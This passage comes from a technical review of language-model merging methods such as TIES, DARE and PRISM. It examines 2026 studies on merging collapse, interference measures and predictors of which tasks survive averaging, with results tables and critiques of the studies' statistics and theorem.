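Other methods try to prevent task vectors from cancelling one another. TIES does this in three steps:

1. Keep only the largest changes in each task vector, often the top 20%, and set the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the positive changes and the negative changes separately, and choose the sign with the larger total size.
3. Average only the changes that have the chosen sign, then multiply by a scale.

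Suppose three experts change one weight by +0.6, −0.2 and −0.1, and all three changes are kept in the first step. Their plain mean is +0.1. TIES selects the positive sign because 0.6 is larger than the combined size of the negative changes, 0.3. It then returns +0.6, even though two of the three experts lowered the weight.

DARE instead sets a random share p of each task vector to zero and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p), which keeps the expected change to each weight the same. With p = 0.9, the remaining changes become ten times as large. The idea is that fine-tuning changes are highly redundant, so a small random sample of them may be enough and would overlap less with the other experts' changes.

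Neither TIES nor DARE removes the harm from training experts for too long before merging them. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, image experts averaged 88.4% accuracy after 256 training steps and 90.0% after 2,048. Yet merges of the longer-trained experts were about 3% less accurate than merges of the shorter-trained ones with task arithmetic, TIES and DARE.

### Merging compared with joint training

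In November 2026, Khan and colleagues compared these methods with joint training and prediction ensembles, using their small model for multiple-choice questions. All the models started from the same released weights.

Averaging runs of the same recipe was safe but brought little benefit. The average of four ordinary runs showed no clear gain, while averages of three beat their members by 0.8 points (95% interval 0.0 to 1.6). Two of the ordinary runs had a barrier of 0.7 points between them.

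The researchers then merged four specialist models, each trained on the ordinary data plus examples for one extra skill: coping with misleading option names, sorting personnel requests, ignoring instructions planted in the text, or reading past long stretches of filler. In the table, 100% means that a merged model matched each specialist on that specialist's skill, and 0% means that it did no better than the ordinary model. The ordinary model's general accuracy was 92.6%.

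| Method | Specialist gain kept (%) | Change in general accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform average (scale ¼) | 52 | +1.7 |
| Task arithmetic, scale ½ | 75 | +1.1 |
| Task arithmetic, scale 1 | 42 | −9.0 |
| TIES, top 20%, scale 1 | 64 | +1.5 |
| DARE, 90% dropped, scale 1 | 38 | −9.5 |
| Ensemble, mean probabilities | 28 | +2.0 |
| Ensemble, most confident model | 54 | +2.4 |
| Joint training, two runs | 116 and 120 | +0.9 and +0.3 |

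Joint training was clearly best. It exceeded 100% because the joint model saw the extra examples for all four skills, while each specialist saw only those for its own skill. It took about as much compute as two ordinary runs, but it requires all the data in one place, and developers must repeat it whenever they add a skill.

Averaging the specialists' output probabilities kept less of their gains than averaging their weights did, so the difference between the two methods cannot be the main reason for the weight average's losses here. A likelier reason is that only one of the four models has each skill, and the other three outweigh it in the average. The uniform weight average kept 75% of the gains with two specialists, 61% with three and 52% with four.

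The poor result at scale 1 may come from random differences between training runs. Khan and colleagues measured each specialist's changes from the ordinary model, so adding all four changes to that model gives the sum of the specialists minus three times the ordinary model. If the random part of every run is independent and has variance 1, the result has variance 4 + 3² = 13, compared with ¼ for the uniform average. From two recipes that they trained several times, they estimate that only about 3% of the squared length of a specialist's change came from the recipe and the rest was random. DARE keeps the same expected sum, so it does not remove this noise.

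TIES beat the uniform average, but part of its advantage may come from making larger changes. Plain task arithmetic at scale ½ kept 75%, almost as much as the 76% kept by the best TIES setting. The researchers chose both settings using the test questions, so the figures are optimistic. The uniform average's result also ranged from 46% to 55% when one specialist was replaced with another run of the same recipe.

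This was a fairly easy case for merging because the specialists shared most of their training data. The study covers only one small model, and language models wrote both the questions and the answers.

The layers that choose the answer held about half of the squared change in each specialist's weights, but copying only those layers into the ordinary model kept none of the gains. Copying the first half of the encoder, with its word embeddings, kept between 44% and 100% of the gains.

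## Which language tasks survive being averaged

In Khan and colleagues' tests, a uniform average of four specialists kept about half of their gains. Averages of larger language models can keep almost all of one skill and lose another completely. In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) investigated what determines which skills survive. They define merging collapse as a large loss of performance in a merged model whose sources each perform well.

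### Eight tasks in one model

Cao and colleagues took eight tasks from GLUE, a standard set of English tests. They fine-tuned eight base models from the Llama, Qwen and T5 families on each task, which gave 64 experts, and then merged the eight experts from each base model. The merging loss is the share of the expert's score that the merged model loses:

merging loss = 1 − (merged score / expert score)

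These are the results of uniform averaging for Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters:

| Task | What the model decides | Expert (%) | Average (%) | Merging loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Whether a film review is positive | 96.0 | 94.5 | 1.6 |
| RTE | Whether one text implies another | 89.9 | 88.1 | 2.0 |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is acceptable English | 86.1 | 82.5 | 4.2 |
| MNLI | Whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, or neither | 90.8 | 86.1 | 5.1 |
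| QNLI | Whether a sentence answers a question | 95.3 | 88.3 | 7.4 |
| MRPC | Whether two news sentences mean the same | 88.0 | 74.0 | 15.9 |
| QQP | Whether two questions mean the same | 88.0 | 63.2 | 28.2 |
| WNLI | What a pronoun refers to | 78.9 | 19.7 | 75.0 |

The mean loss was 17.4%, and WNLI alone contributed more than half of it.

The amount of training data does not explain the order. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) lists more than 360,000 training examples each for MNLI and QQP, but 2,500 for RTE and 634 for WNLI. MNLI and RTE survived averaging, while QQP and WNLI did not.

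Cao and colleagues also merged adapters, the small sets of weight changes that LoRA training produces. They drew 25 random groups of eight from 64 adapters for one Mistral model. In two thirds of the groups, the worst-hit task lost more than 30%. Only one group kept every task within 10% of its original score.

### Does the merging method matter?

Besides uniform averaging, the researchers tried task arithmetic, TIES, DARE and SLERP, which averages along an arc instead of a straight line. They tested whether the losses differed by task or by method more than chance would explain. For the GLUE experts, the p-value was about 2 × 10⁻³⁶ for tasks and 0.575 for methods; for the adapters, it was about 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 0.99. They conclude that collapse depends mainly on the task.

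There is strong evidence that the task affects how much is lost in merging, but not that the choice of method has no effect. On Qwen2.5-7B, the mean loss was about 17% with uniform averaging, task arithmetic and SLERP, 26% with TIES and 63% with DARE. The test for differences between methods counted the large differences between tasks as noise, which can hide a real difference between methods.

The merging method also affected which tasks lost performance. With TIES, the Qwen2.5-7B merge scored 62.2% on CoLA, 20 points below the uniform average, but scored two points above it on MNLI. No method recovered performance on QQP or WNLI at this size. With the larger Qwen2.5-14B, however, DARE reached 76.0% on QQP, compared with 62.4% for the uniform average.

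### A merged model that always answers no

Wang and colleagues report that 63% of QQP's question pairs have different meanings, so a model that always answers "no" scores about 63%. The Qwen2.5-7B merges scored 63.2% with all five methods. The five merged networks very likely gave the same answer to nearly every pair, because different networks would rarely get the same score otherwise.

QQP's merging loss of 28% is therefore about as large as it can be for a model that gives valid answers but can't tell the pairs apart. On QNLI, whose two labels are equally common, always giving one answer would produce a loss of about 48%, so merging losses on different tasks are not directly comparable.

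The averaged model scored 74.0% on MRPC, only six points better than always answering "yes", because 68% of the pairs in that dataset have the same meaning. The DARE merge scored 31.6%, about what always answering "no" would give.

### Accuracy far below chance

WNLI has two labels, so 19.7% is much worse than guessing. According to *Human vs. Muppet* (2019), no system on the GLUE leaderboard at that time had done better on WNLI than always choosing the most common label.

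Each example pairs a sentence containing a pronoun with a second sentence that replaces the pronoun. For instance, "Rosa asked Mina for the code because she had forgotten it" implies "Rosa had forgotten the code". If "but" replaces "because", "she" refers to Mina, and the implication fails.

The WNLI validation set has only 71 examples, according to *SPAFIT* (2024). Every WNLI score for the Qwen models matches a whole number of correct answers out of 71, and 19.7% is 14 correct. One example changes the score by 1.4 points, so the small differences between methods mean little. But the small sample cannot explain the low score, because random guessing would produce 14 or fewer correct answers less than once in a million attempts.

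A constant answer is also unlikely to explain the 19.7% score. Its label would have to make up about a fifth of the examples, but the training labels are evenly balanced and 65% of the test labels are "no".

The averaged model may often have replied with something other than the two permitted labels, such as "neutral", which is a label in MNLI. If it gave a valid answer to only 28 of the 71 examples and guessed on those, it would get about 14 right. Other merges probably did produce invalid replies. The DARE merge of Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.0% on both SST-2 and CoLA, although random guesses between two labels would sometimes be right.

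Another possibility is that the average solved the examples but reversed the labels. Suppose the experts had learned to answer with 0 or 1, and "yes" was 1 for WNLI but 0 for RTE and QNLI. An average of these experts could follow the majority's numbering and give the wrong number for a problem it had solved. If all the replies were valid, swapping them would give these scores:

| Model | Expert (%) | Uniform average (%) | Average with answers swapped (%) |
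|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 73.2 | 38.0 | 62.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9 | 19.7 | 80.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 84.5 | 12.7 | 87.3 |

The swapped scores rise with model size, as we would expect if the larger models were better at the task. For the two larger models, the swapped scores exceed the expert's score.

Memorization could produce the same pattern. Wang and colleagues warn that some second sentences appear in both the training and validation sets, and that a model will get the matching validation examples wrong if it memorizes the training examples. For example, a model that had memorized "Rosa had forgotten the code" as true would give the wrong answer when "but" replaced "because". Larger models may also memorize more.

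Cao and colleagues report scores but not the models' replies, so we cannot tell which explanation is right. Comparing the probabilities of the two permitted labels would remove the effect of invalid replies. Testing the averaged model on WNLI's training examples would then distinguish the other two explanations, because a model that had memorized them would do well and a model with reversed labels would do badly. Until someone runs both checks, WNLI is poor evidence that averaging destroys what an expert model has learned.

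### Distance between hidden states

To find out what predicts collapse, Cao and colleagues merged all 28 pairs of their Qwen2.5-3B experts. They compared the losses with four measures of conflict between task vectors:

- the size of the difference between the two vectors, relative to their combined size
- the share of weights that the experts changed in opposite directions
- the size of the difference at those weights alone
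- the cosine similarity of the two vectors

They also ran each expert on the same 40 inputs, five from each task, and measured the distance between the experts' hidden states in the last layer.

With uniform averaging, hidden-state distance predicted the loss (p = 0.001), but none of the four weight measures was a statistically significant predictor (p = 0.098 to 0.460). The other methods gave similar results except DARE, where none of the measures predicted the loss reliably.

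The paper gives p-values but not the strength of the correlations. With 28 pairs, the p-value of 0.001 for hidden-state distance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6, and the p-values for the weight measures correspond to correlations between about 0.15 and 0.32. Hidden-state distance did better, but the weight measures could still be somewhat informative. The 28 pairs also aren't independent, because each expert appears in seven of them and 13 pairs include QQP or WNLI.

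For merges of eight experts, Cao and colleagues rescale the distances into similarities from 0 to 1. A task's difficulty score is 1 divided by its mean similarity to the other tasks. WNLI, with a mean similarity of 0.20, scored 4.89, QQP scored 2.51, and the other six scored between 1.47 and 1.78. The correlation between this score and the loss from uniform averaging is 0.95 over all eight tasks. Without WNLI and QQP it is 0.63, which is not statistically significant with only six tasks.

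The adapters show the same limitation. In one group, the task with by far the highest difficulty score, 8.15, lost 76% under uniform averaging. But two other tasks, with scores of only 1.62 and 1.94, lost 30% and 40%. A task with a score of 2.22 improved slightly. The score seems better at identifying an extreme outlier than at ranking the remaining tasks.

Cao and colleagues also replaced the worst task in another group with tasks that had lower difficulty scores. With TIES, the group's worst loss fell from 71% to 18% in one version and 19% in another. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because almost any replacement for a task that had already collapsed would have helped. The other seven tasks had each lost at most 17% under uniform averaging.

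A language model computes its next word from the last layer's hidden state, so experts that use different label words can have distant hidden states even if they extract the same meaning from the text. If WNLI failed because of its labels, the distance between hidden states could have reflected the conflicting label words rather than a difference in knowledge.

Image models provide some independent support. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mergeability*, merged 190 pairs of CLIP experts. With uniform averaging, the accuracy kept after merging had a correlation of −0.31 with the distance between the experts' activations, but just 0.03 with the cosine similarity of their task vectors. With TIES, the correlation with activation distance was only −0.09.

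No single measurement was a strong predictor in their study. A weighted combination of 28 measurements did better. On pairs that included a task left out of the fitting, its correlations with the results of uniform averaging were 0.59 and 0.70 for two image patch sizes. The difference between the experts' loss gradients contributed most consistently. Activation distance is therefore one of several useful predictors.

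### What the theorem proves

Cao and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why hidden-state distance matters. Let hᵢ(x) be expert i's hidden state for input x, and h(x) the merged model's. Let Δ be the largest distance between any two experts, where the squared distance is the mean of ‖hᵢ(x) − hⱼ(x)‖² over inputs. The merged model's distortion D is its mean squared distance from the expert it resembles least:

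D = maxᵢ E‖h(x) − hᵢ(x)‖²

If each hidden state contains d numbers, the theorem gives two limits:

- Every merged model has D ≥ Δ²/4.
- At least one weighted average has D ≤ Δ²d/(2(d + 1)).

The lower limit holds because the two most distant experts are Δ apart, so no merged model can be closer than Δ/2 to both. The upper limit comes from Jung's theorem, which bounds the radius of the smallest ball containing a set of points. Its factor is ¼ when d = 1 and nearly ½ when d is in the thousands.

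The paper's introduction mistakenly presents the upper limit as a lower limit for any average. If there are two experts and the average's hidden state lies halfway between theirs, the distortion is Δ²/4 however large d is. The theorem also states that Δ²/4 is always attainable, which is wrong for more than two experts. If three experts' hidden states lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle, the lowest possible distortion is Δ²/3, at the triangle's centre.

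The proof of the upper limit also has a gap, because it optimizes the mixing proportions for a single input, but a merged model must use the same proportions for every input. Applying Jung's theorem to all the inputs together closes the gap if hidden states are linear in the weights. The factor for N experts then becomes (N − 1)/(2N), or 7/16 for eight experts.

These limits apply to the best weighted average, and a uniform average can do much worse. Suppose seven experts have identical hidden states and the eighth is a distance Δ away. The uniform average is Δ/8 from the seven but 7Δ/8 from the eighth, so D is 0.77Δ². This could be why performance drops most on an outlier such as WNLI.

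A larger problem is that the theorem assumes linear connectivity, meaning that every weighted average of the experts has low training loss. If that were true for all the tasks, there would be no collapse on the training data to explain. The proof also treats hidden states as linear in the weights, which does not follow from linear connectivity. For example, if we add a third layer that multiplies by zero to the earlier networks (3, 1) and (1, 3), both networks and their average always output zero, so all three have the same loss. But the hidden value before the last layer is 3x in both networks and 4x in the average.

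*Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* proves that if two classifiers each have an error of at most ε, and mixing their weights mixes their features in the same proportions at every layer, up to a change of scale, then every network on the line between them has an error of at most 2ε. When both networks classify an input correctly, both give the right class the highest score, so it also has the highest score in any mixture of the two. Errors can therefore occur only on inputs that at least one network gets wrong, and these make up at most 2ε of the data.

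For experts fine-tuned from the same starting weights, it may still be reasonable to treat hidden states as approximately linear in the weights. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, found that averaging the weights of such experts gave features close to the average of their features, even when the loss was not constant along the line between their weights. They tested image networks and T5 language models, and longer pretraining improved the approximation. Cao and colleagues could therefore assume this linearity directly, without also assuming linear connectivity.

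Even then, the theorem would limit the distortion of hidden states, not the loss of accuracy, and hidden states can shift without changing the model's answer. Cao and colleagues did not compare their merged models' distortion with either limit, so their correlations support the general idea that distance matters but do not test the limits themselves.

### What the base model already knew

*Will it Merge?* looks for the cause in the base model instead. The researchers took 1,931 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions about people, places and other entities, and gave each one eight possible answers. Llama-3.2-3B answered 1,107 correctly without further training. For each of the other 824, they trained a separate adapter on the relevant Wikipedia page. This corrected 639 of the answers.

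They then merged each successful adapter with 50 random others, and repeated this several times with a different set of others. An adapter's mergeability score is the share of these merges in which the merged model still answered the adapter's question correctly. They mainly used KNOTS, a method that aligns the adapters' changes before combining them.

Adapters with higher scores tended to correct smaller mistakes, as measured by the gap between the probabilities the base model gave to its preferred answer and to the correct one. The size of an adapter's weight change was almost unrelated to its score, with a correlation of about 0.1.

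The base model's initial probabilities may explain this result. If it gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.32 and the correct one 0.30, even a greatly weakened adapter might reverse their order. If the probabilities are 0.80 and 0.05, most of the adapter's effect may have to survive averaging.

The researchers also tested 81 tasks whose adapters scored at least 99% on their own. Tasks merged better when the base model was already more accurate on them. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because a merge that loses everything the adapter learned still scores as well as the base model, which might be 90% on one task and 20% on another. The PopQA test avoids this problem because the base model got every question in it wrong.

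The evidence from plain averaging is mixed. Averaging PopQA adapters for Qwen2.5-3B without KNOTS removed the link with prior knowledge. Nearly every adapter either always survived or always failed, which left few intermediate scores to compare. When all the weights were fine-tuned instead of adapters, the link generally held with plain averaging.

They conclude that how well an adapter merges depends mainly on the adapter itself, not on its partners. Adapters with perfect scores stayed almost equally accurate whether their new partners usually merged well or badly. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues argue instead that success depends on both the partner and the merging method. The two studies used different models and methods. The partner test also covered only the most robust adapters, so weaker ones might depend more on their partners.

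A model trained on an outlier task can also look like one that merges badly with every model. In Cao and colleagues' measurements, WNLI's similarity to each of the seven other tasks was below 0.45. The WNLI model might merge badly with the other seven models because its task differs from theirs, and still merge well with an expert that used the same labels.

Cao and colleagues do not report how well the base models did on GLUE before fine-tuning, so their experiments do not test the role of prior knowledge. Measuring this would be especially useful for WNLI. If the base models could already solve it when given a clear choice of answers, the labels would be a more likely cause of the collapse than missing knowledge.

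## Predicting failure when merging mathematics and code models

Cao and colleagues found that comparing experts' weights gave little warning of a merging collapse. But in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) correctly predicted 12 of 14 outcomes from the weights alone, before testing the merged models. Their main example combines two public experts built from Qwen2.5-7B, one for mathematics and one for code.

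### A merge that does worse than its base model

Lee and colleagues averaged each model's scores on six standard tests of school mathematics, science, general knowledge, common misconceptions and everyday reasoning. The mathematics expert scored 61.5%, the code expert 64.8% and the merged model 49.5%. The base model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 68.0%, so both experts had lost some general ability before merging, and the six-test mean is a poor measure of their special skills. Lee and colleagues therefore compare merges with the base model, calling a merge destructive if it scores far below the base and harmless if it scores near or above it.

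The merge that scored 49.5% is milder than a uniform average. Its weights are

merged weights = θ₀ + c × (mean task vector)

A uniform average has c = 1. Lee and colleagues use c = 1/K for K experts, so with two experts they add only half the mean task vector. They also shorten the longer task vector to the length of the shorter one. They merge only the feed-forward layers and leave the attention layers between them at their pretrained values.

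The table shows the effect of increasing c. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, MATH contains harder competition problems, and HumanEval contains short Python programming tasks.

| c | Six-test mean (%) | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) | HumanEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 68.0 | 83.8 | 38.2 | 56.7 |
| 0.3 | 63.4 | 69.2 | 29.0 | 33.5 |
| 0.5 (default) | 49.5 | 23.0 | 5.8 | 13.4 |
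| 0.7 | 35.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 28.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

At c = 1, the mean score across the six tests is about chance level. SLERP at the midpoint, which is numerically close to the uniform average of these two models, scored 30.0%. The true average therefore does even worse than the headline figure suggests.

### Measuring disagreement at each weight

Let τₖ be expert k's change to one weight, after any shortening, and let m be the mean change over the K experts. The variance of the changes is

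(1/K) Σ (τₖ − m)² = (1/K) Σ τₖ² − 2m × (1/K) Σ τₖ + m²

The sum in the middle term, divided by K, is just m, which leaves

variance = (1/K) Σ τₖ² − m²

The variance is the mean of the squared changes minus the square of the mean change. Lee and colleagues call it interference. If two experts change a weight by 2 and −1, the mean of the squared changes is (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 and the square of the mean change is 0.5² = 0.25, so the interference is 2.25.

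With two experts, the interference is always a quarter of the squared gap between their changes. Very different situations can therefore have the same interference. One expert may have changed a weight that the other left alone, or the two may have pushed it in opposite directions. To tell these apart, Lee and colleagues add up the positive changes (P) and the sizes of the negative changes (N) and define

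cancellation = (2/K) × (the smaller of P and N)², but never more than the interference

They call the rest dispersion. It includes one-sided changes, which may hold knowledge that only one expert has.

| Changes by the two experts | Mean | Interference | Cancellation | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and −1.5 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0 |
| 2 and −1 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 3 and 0 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 |

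### From interference to a warning score

The warning score estimates how much noise a merge adds to the base model. Lee and colleagues assume that each expert's change consists of a useful part, which all the experts share, and a random part. The random parts have mean zero and the same variance v, and they are independent from one expert to the next. Averaging K experts then leaves a variance of v/K, and multiplying by c turns this into c²v/K. Nobody knows v, so Lee and colleagues substitute the measured interference I, averaged over the merged weights, and take the square root:

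score = c√(I/K)

For a model with 7 billion parameters, the underlying measurements take about two minutes on an ordinary processor and need no data.

The score depends on strong assumptions. It counts anything that only the mathematics expert learned as noise, and it requires the experts' random parts to be independent, which may not be true if they trained on overlapping text. With two experts and a fixed c, the score is proportional to the distance between them after shortening. Distance alone was a poor guide to loss barriers in Neyshabur and colleagues' experiments, so the score should be judged by how well it predicts the results of real merges.

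### Forecasts for 22 merges

Lee and colleagues evaluated 22 merges of two to eight experts from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families. Seven were destructive, meaning that their mean score on six tests fell more than 10 points below the base model's or their perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose above 100. The other 15 scored within about a point of the base model or beat it.

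The table lists all seven destructive merges and the harmless merge with the highest score. Scores are in thousandths, and the warning threshold is 1.9.

| Experts | Score | Base model (%) | Merged model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese and biomedical text, 1.5B | 5.19 | 56.1 | 35.8 |
| Mathematics and code, 1.5B | 4.94 | 56.3 | 37.1 |
| Mathematics and code, 7B | 4.25 | 68.0 | 49.5 |
| Reasoning and code, 7B | 4.24 | 68.1 | 49.7 |
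| Grading mathematics and code, 7B | 4.17 | 68.1 | 53.7 |
| Mathematics and finance, 7B | 0.65 | 68.1 | 37.0 |
| Code and instruction-tuned code, 7B | 0.19 | 68.1 | 39.3 |
| Harmless: mathematics and chat, DeepSeek 7B | 0.23 | 46.8 | 48.1 |

Five of the seven destructive merges exceeded the threshold, and none of the 15 harmless ones did. Lee and colleagues chose the threshold after seeing nine of these merges, so the 14 predictions they made afterwards are a better test. Twelve of those were correct, three for destructive merges and nine for harmless ones, while predicting "harmless" every time would have given nine correct predictions. The two errors were the last two destructive merges in the table, which they expected to be harmless.

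The three successful warnings also cover a narrow range of models. Lee and colleagues trained one of the pairs to push it past the threshold, and the other two pairs include the same code expert as the original example. Applied to the two-model merges among the 22, a rule against using any of Qwen's code models would have flagged five of the six destructive public merges, one more than the score did, with no false alarms. Such a rule is easy to invent afterwards, and it would have wrongly excluded two harmless pairs that Lee and colleagues tested separately. But its success on the 22 shows how much of the evidence comes from one line of code models. Lee and colleagues also scored 28 public pairs with no code expert, and all scored below half the threshold.

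### The two collapses that the score missed

The missed merges combine experts that barely disagree. Lee and colleagues replaced the interference in their formula with the mean squared change, which measures how far the experts moved from the base whether or not they agree. This simpler score separated destructive from harmless merges in all 22 cases, and its lowest value for a destructive merge was 21 times its highest for a harmless one. They made this comparison after they knew the outcomes, so the score still needs to be tested on new merges.

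The same figures give an upper limit on the angle between the two task vectors in each missed pair. For two task vectors of equal length at an angle θ, the interference is (1 − cos θ)/2 times the mean squared change. The angle must therefore be less than about 16 degrees for mathematics and finance, and less than about 5 degrees for the two code models. A small angle makes sense for the code models, because the instruction-tuned one is the basic one with some further training.

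Two such similar models should average well, but with c = ½ the merge lands about halfway back to Qwen2.5-7B, with half-changed feed-forward layers attached to unchanged attention layers. The collapse may therefore have little to do with differences between the experts, and the default setting may do more harm here than a uniform average would. Testing a true uniform average of the two code models, and a model halfway between the base and one code model, would help settle this. If the average worked and the halfway model failed, the problem would come from interpolating between the base and the expert. That problem could also contribute to the collapse of the mathematics and code merge, which uses the same code model.

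### Longer training and higher learning rates

To see how experts become hard to merge, Lee and colleagues continued pretraining two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, one on Japanese web pages and the other on biomedical abstracts. They merged the copies at regular intervals and calculated the score.

At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the score grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens (words and word pieces) each copy was trained on. After a billion tokens, the score was 0.70 and the merge was still harmless, with the merged model averaging 55.4% across six tests, compared with 56.1% for the base model. If the score kept growing this way, it would cross the threshold of 1.9 at about 7.5 billion tokens.

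They then raised the learning rate fivefold and trained each copy on another billion tokens. The score rose to 5.19. It would have been only about 1.0 under the square-root trend, so the higher learning rate accounts for most of the increase. Both experts had improved on their own kind of text, with perplexity falling from 16.7 to 12.2 for Japanese and from 7.2 to 7.0 for biomedicine, but the merge had become destructive, with a mean of 35.8%.

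### What the PRISM repair keeps

For merges above the threshold, Lee and colleagues propose a repair called PRISM:

1. Shorten the task vectors to the length of the shortest and average them.
2. For each layer, take the square root of the mean interference, σ, and set a cutoff of σ√(2 ln n), where n is the number of merged weights in the layer. With around 100 million weights, the cutoff is about 6σ.
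3. Set every averaged change smaller than the cutoff to zero, and move the others toward zero by the same amount. With a cutoff of 5, changes of 7, −6 and 3 become 2, −1 and 0.
4. If less than 0.1% of a weight matrix would still change, lower the cutoff so that about 0.1% does.
5. Multiply what remains by c and add it to the base model.

To protect one-sided changes, PRISM skips the cutoff when cancellation makes up less than a tenth of the total interference. Both missed collapses are below that threshold, so PRISM would not have repaired them even if the score had flagged them.

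On the mathematics and code merge, PRISM raised the six-test mean from 49.5% to 67.8%. TIES reached 61.1% and DARE 30.0%, while Model Stock, which also pulls the average back toward the base, reached 53.2%. But the base model already scored 68.0%, so avoiding collapse does not require keeping any expertise. These are the results on tests closer to the experts' specialities:

| Test | Base (%) | Mathematics expert (%) | Code expert (%) | Default merge (%) | PRISM (%) |
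|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.8 | 83.8 | 82.4 | 23.0 | 82.4 |
| MATH | 38.2 | 53.6 | 41.4 | 5.8 | 30.2 |
| HumanEval | 56.7 | 34.1 | 59.8 | 13.4 | 51.2 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 63.8 | 56.2 | 68.4 | 27.4 | 62.8 |

PRISM did worse than the base model on all four benchmarks. On MATH, it scored 8 points below the base model and 23 below the mathematics expert.

The repaired model is very close to the base, since PRISM's change is only 2.2% as long as the mean task vector. Lee and colleagues also prevented the collapse by simply shrinking the whole mean task vector to that length, without selecting any weights, which gave a six-test mean of 68.1%.

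Choosing which weights to change may help a little with code. In a second evaluation, which used a different prompt and stricter checks, PRISM beat the base by 1.2 to 3.1 points on four coding measures, while the uniformly shrunk version scored slightly below the base on all four. PRISM's largest gain was five more of HumanEval's 164 problems.

The interference also had little effect on which weights PRISM kept. The 0.1% minimum applied in every layer of this merge, so PRISM kept the largest 0.1% of the averaged changes in each matrix, regardless of the disagreement between the experts. Tripling the cutoff produced exactly the same model.

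### Can weights predict failure?

Cao and colleagues' weak results with weight measures are compatible with Lee and colleagues' forecasts because the measurements differ. All four of Cao and colleagues' weight measures are ratios, shares or cosines, so doubling every task vector doesn't change them, but it doubles Lee and colleagues' score, which also depends on absolute size.

Both studies found that conflict in sign or direction is a poor predictor of whether a merge will fail. In Lee and colleagues' 22 merges, harmless merges usually had more conflict than destructive ones. In a random pair of one destructive and one harmless merge, the destructive one has the larger share of cancellation only 25% of the time. Experts with very little training can differ in the direction of almost every weight change and still merge safely, because the changes are tiny.

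Another of their experiments separates the effects of size and direction more directly. They used singular value decomposition to keep only the eight largest patterns per matrix in each task vector of the mathematics and code merge. This made the experts' weight changes less similar, with 53% of their mean squared change surviving the average instead of 63%. But the default merge's score rose from 49.5% to 65.1%. Discarding most of the patterns also shortened the task vectors, which apparently mattered more than the loss of similarity.

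The studies also predict different kinds of failure. Cao and colleagues ask how much of each expert's score on its own task survives, while Lee and colleagues ask whether the merged model falls below the base on general tests. A merge can be harmless on general tests and still lose everything its experts learned. For example, adding Qwen's instruction-tuned model to the mathematics and code experts gave a harmless merge with a six-test mean of 68.6%. The new expert had probably moved very little from the base, so the shortening rule shrank the other two task vectors to match. The scores imply that the typical disagreement at each weight fell about 55-fold, so the merged model probably kept little of the mathematics or code expertise.

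A fair comparison would calculate every predictor on the same merges:

- Train experts on many tasks, with several learning rates and training lengths for each, so that the size of the weight changes varies separately from the task.
- Merge them in pairs by true uniform averaging. For some pairs, also multiply both task vectors by the same factor, which changes their size but not their direction.
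- Before merging, record the length of the mean task vector, Lee and colleagues' score, Cao and colleagues' four ratios, the distance between hidden states, and the base model's accuracy on each task, which *Will it Merge?* links to successful merging.
- Measure both the loss on each expert's own task and the change in general ability relative to the base.
- Fix the prediction rules on some tasks and test them on pairs that include new ones.

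In the closest existing study, Zhou and colleagues compared 28 measurements, including the distance and angle between task vectors. Some measurements correlated with success for one merging method but with failure for another. However, the study covered image classifiers and did not vary the size and direction of the task vectors separately.

### How long to train adapters

If the size of the weight changes matters most, experts with less training should merge better. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, researchers at Amazon tested this on Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters. They trained LoRA adapters for mathematics, code, instruction following, multilingual tasks and safety. For each adapter, they found the number of training steps that gave the lowest loss on held-out data, and saved copies at 0.25 to 5 times that number.

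Plain averaging worked best with adapters that had stopped early, at a quarter to three quarters of the optimum. By five times the optimum, its average score on the four skills other than safety had fallen by 14 to 23 points. TIES instead peaked at 1.5 to 5 times the optimum, depending on model size, and scored 2.5 to 8.7 points higher there than at the optimum.

Safety training followed a similar pattern. With the largest model, the plain average refused 25.5% of harmful requests when each adapter had trained to its optimum, but only 6% when each had trained five times as long. TIES refused 53.5% at the optimum and 68.5% at three times the optimal training length. TIES may refuse more partly because it makes larger changes to the weights. The plain average keeps only a fifth of a change made by the safety adapter alone, while TIES leaves out experts that would move a weight in the opposite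 direction.

The Amazon researchers hypothesize that overtraining adds small, conflicting changes, which TIES removes and averaging keeps. By contrast, *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* found that longer training made TIES merges worse. The Amazon experiments used larger language models, adapters with more capacity and a learning rate that never fell, and any of these might explain the disagreement. Neither study gives a training length that we could safely apply to other models.

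In *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose forecasting whether an adapter will merge successfully from the first tenth of its training. Their program, MergeProbe, compares the directions of two adapters' weight changes, their gradients and their effects on hidden states, then recommends merging the adapters, changing their proportions, removing some parts or keeping the adapters separate. They argue that an adapter settles on a direction early and then mostly moves further along it, and that interference depends almost entirely on direction.

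That would contradict Lee and colleagues, but the evidence is very weak because Tang and colleagues' tables and figures come from a simulator and small pilot runs. They programmed the simulator so that early measurements would contain information about the final result, so successful predictions in the simulator cannot show that real adapters behave this way. The idea is worth testing because stopping a bad training run early would save more compute than rejecting a finished expert.

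### Larger models

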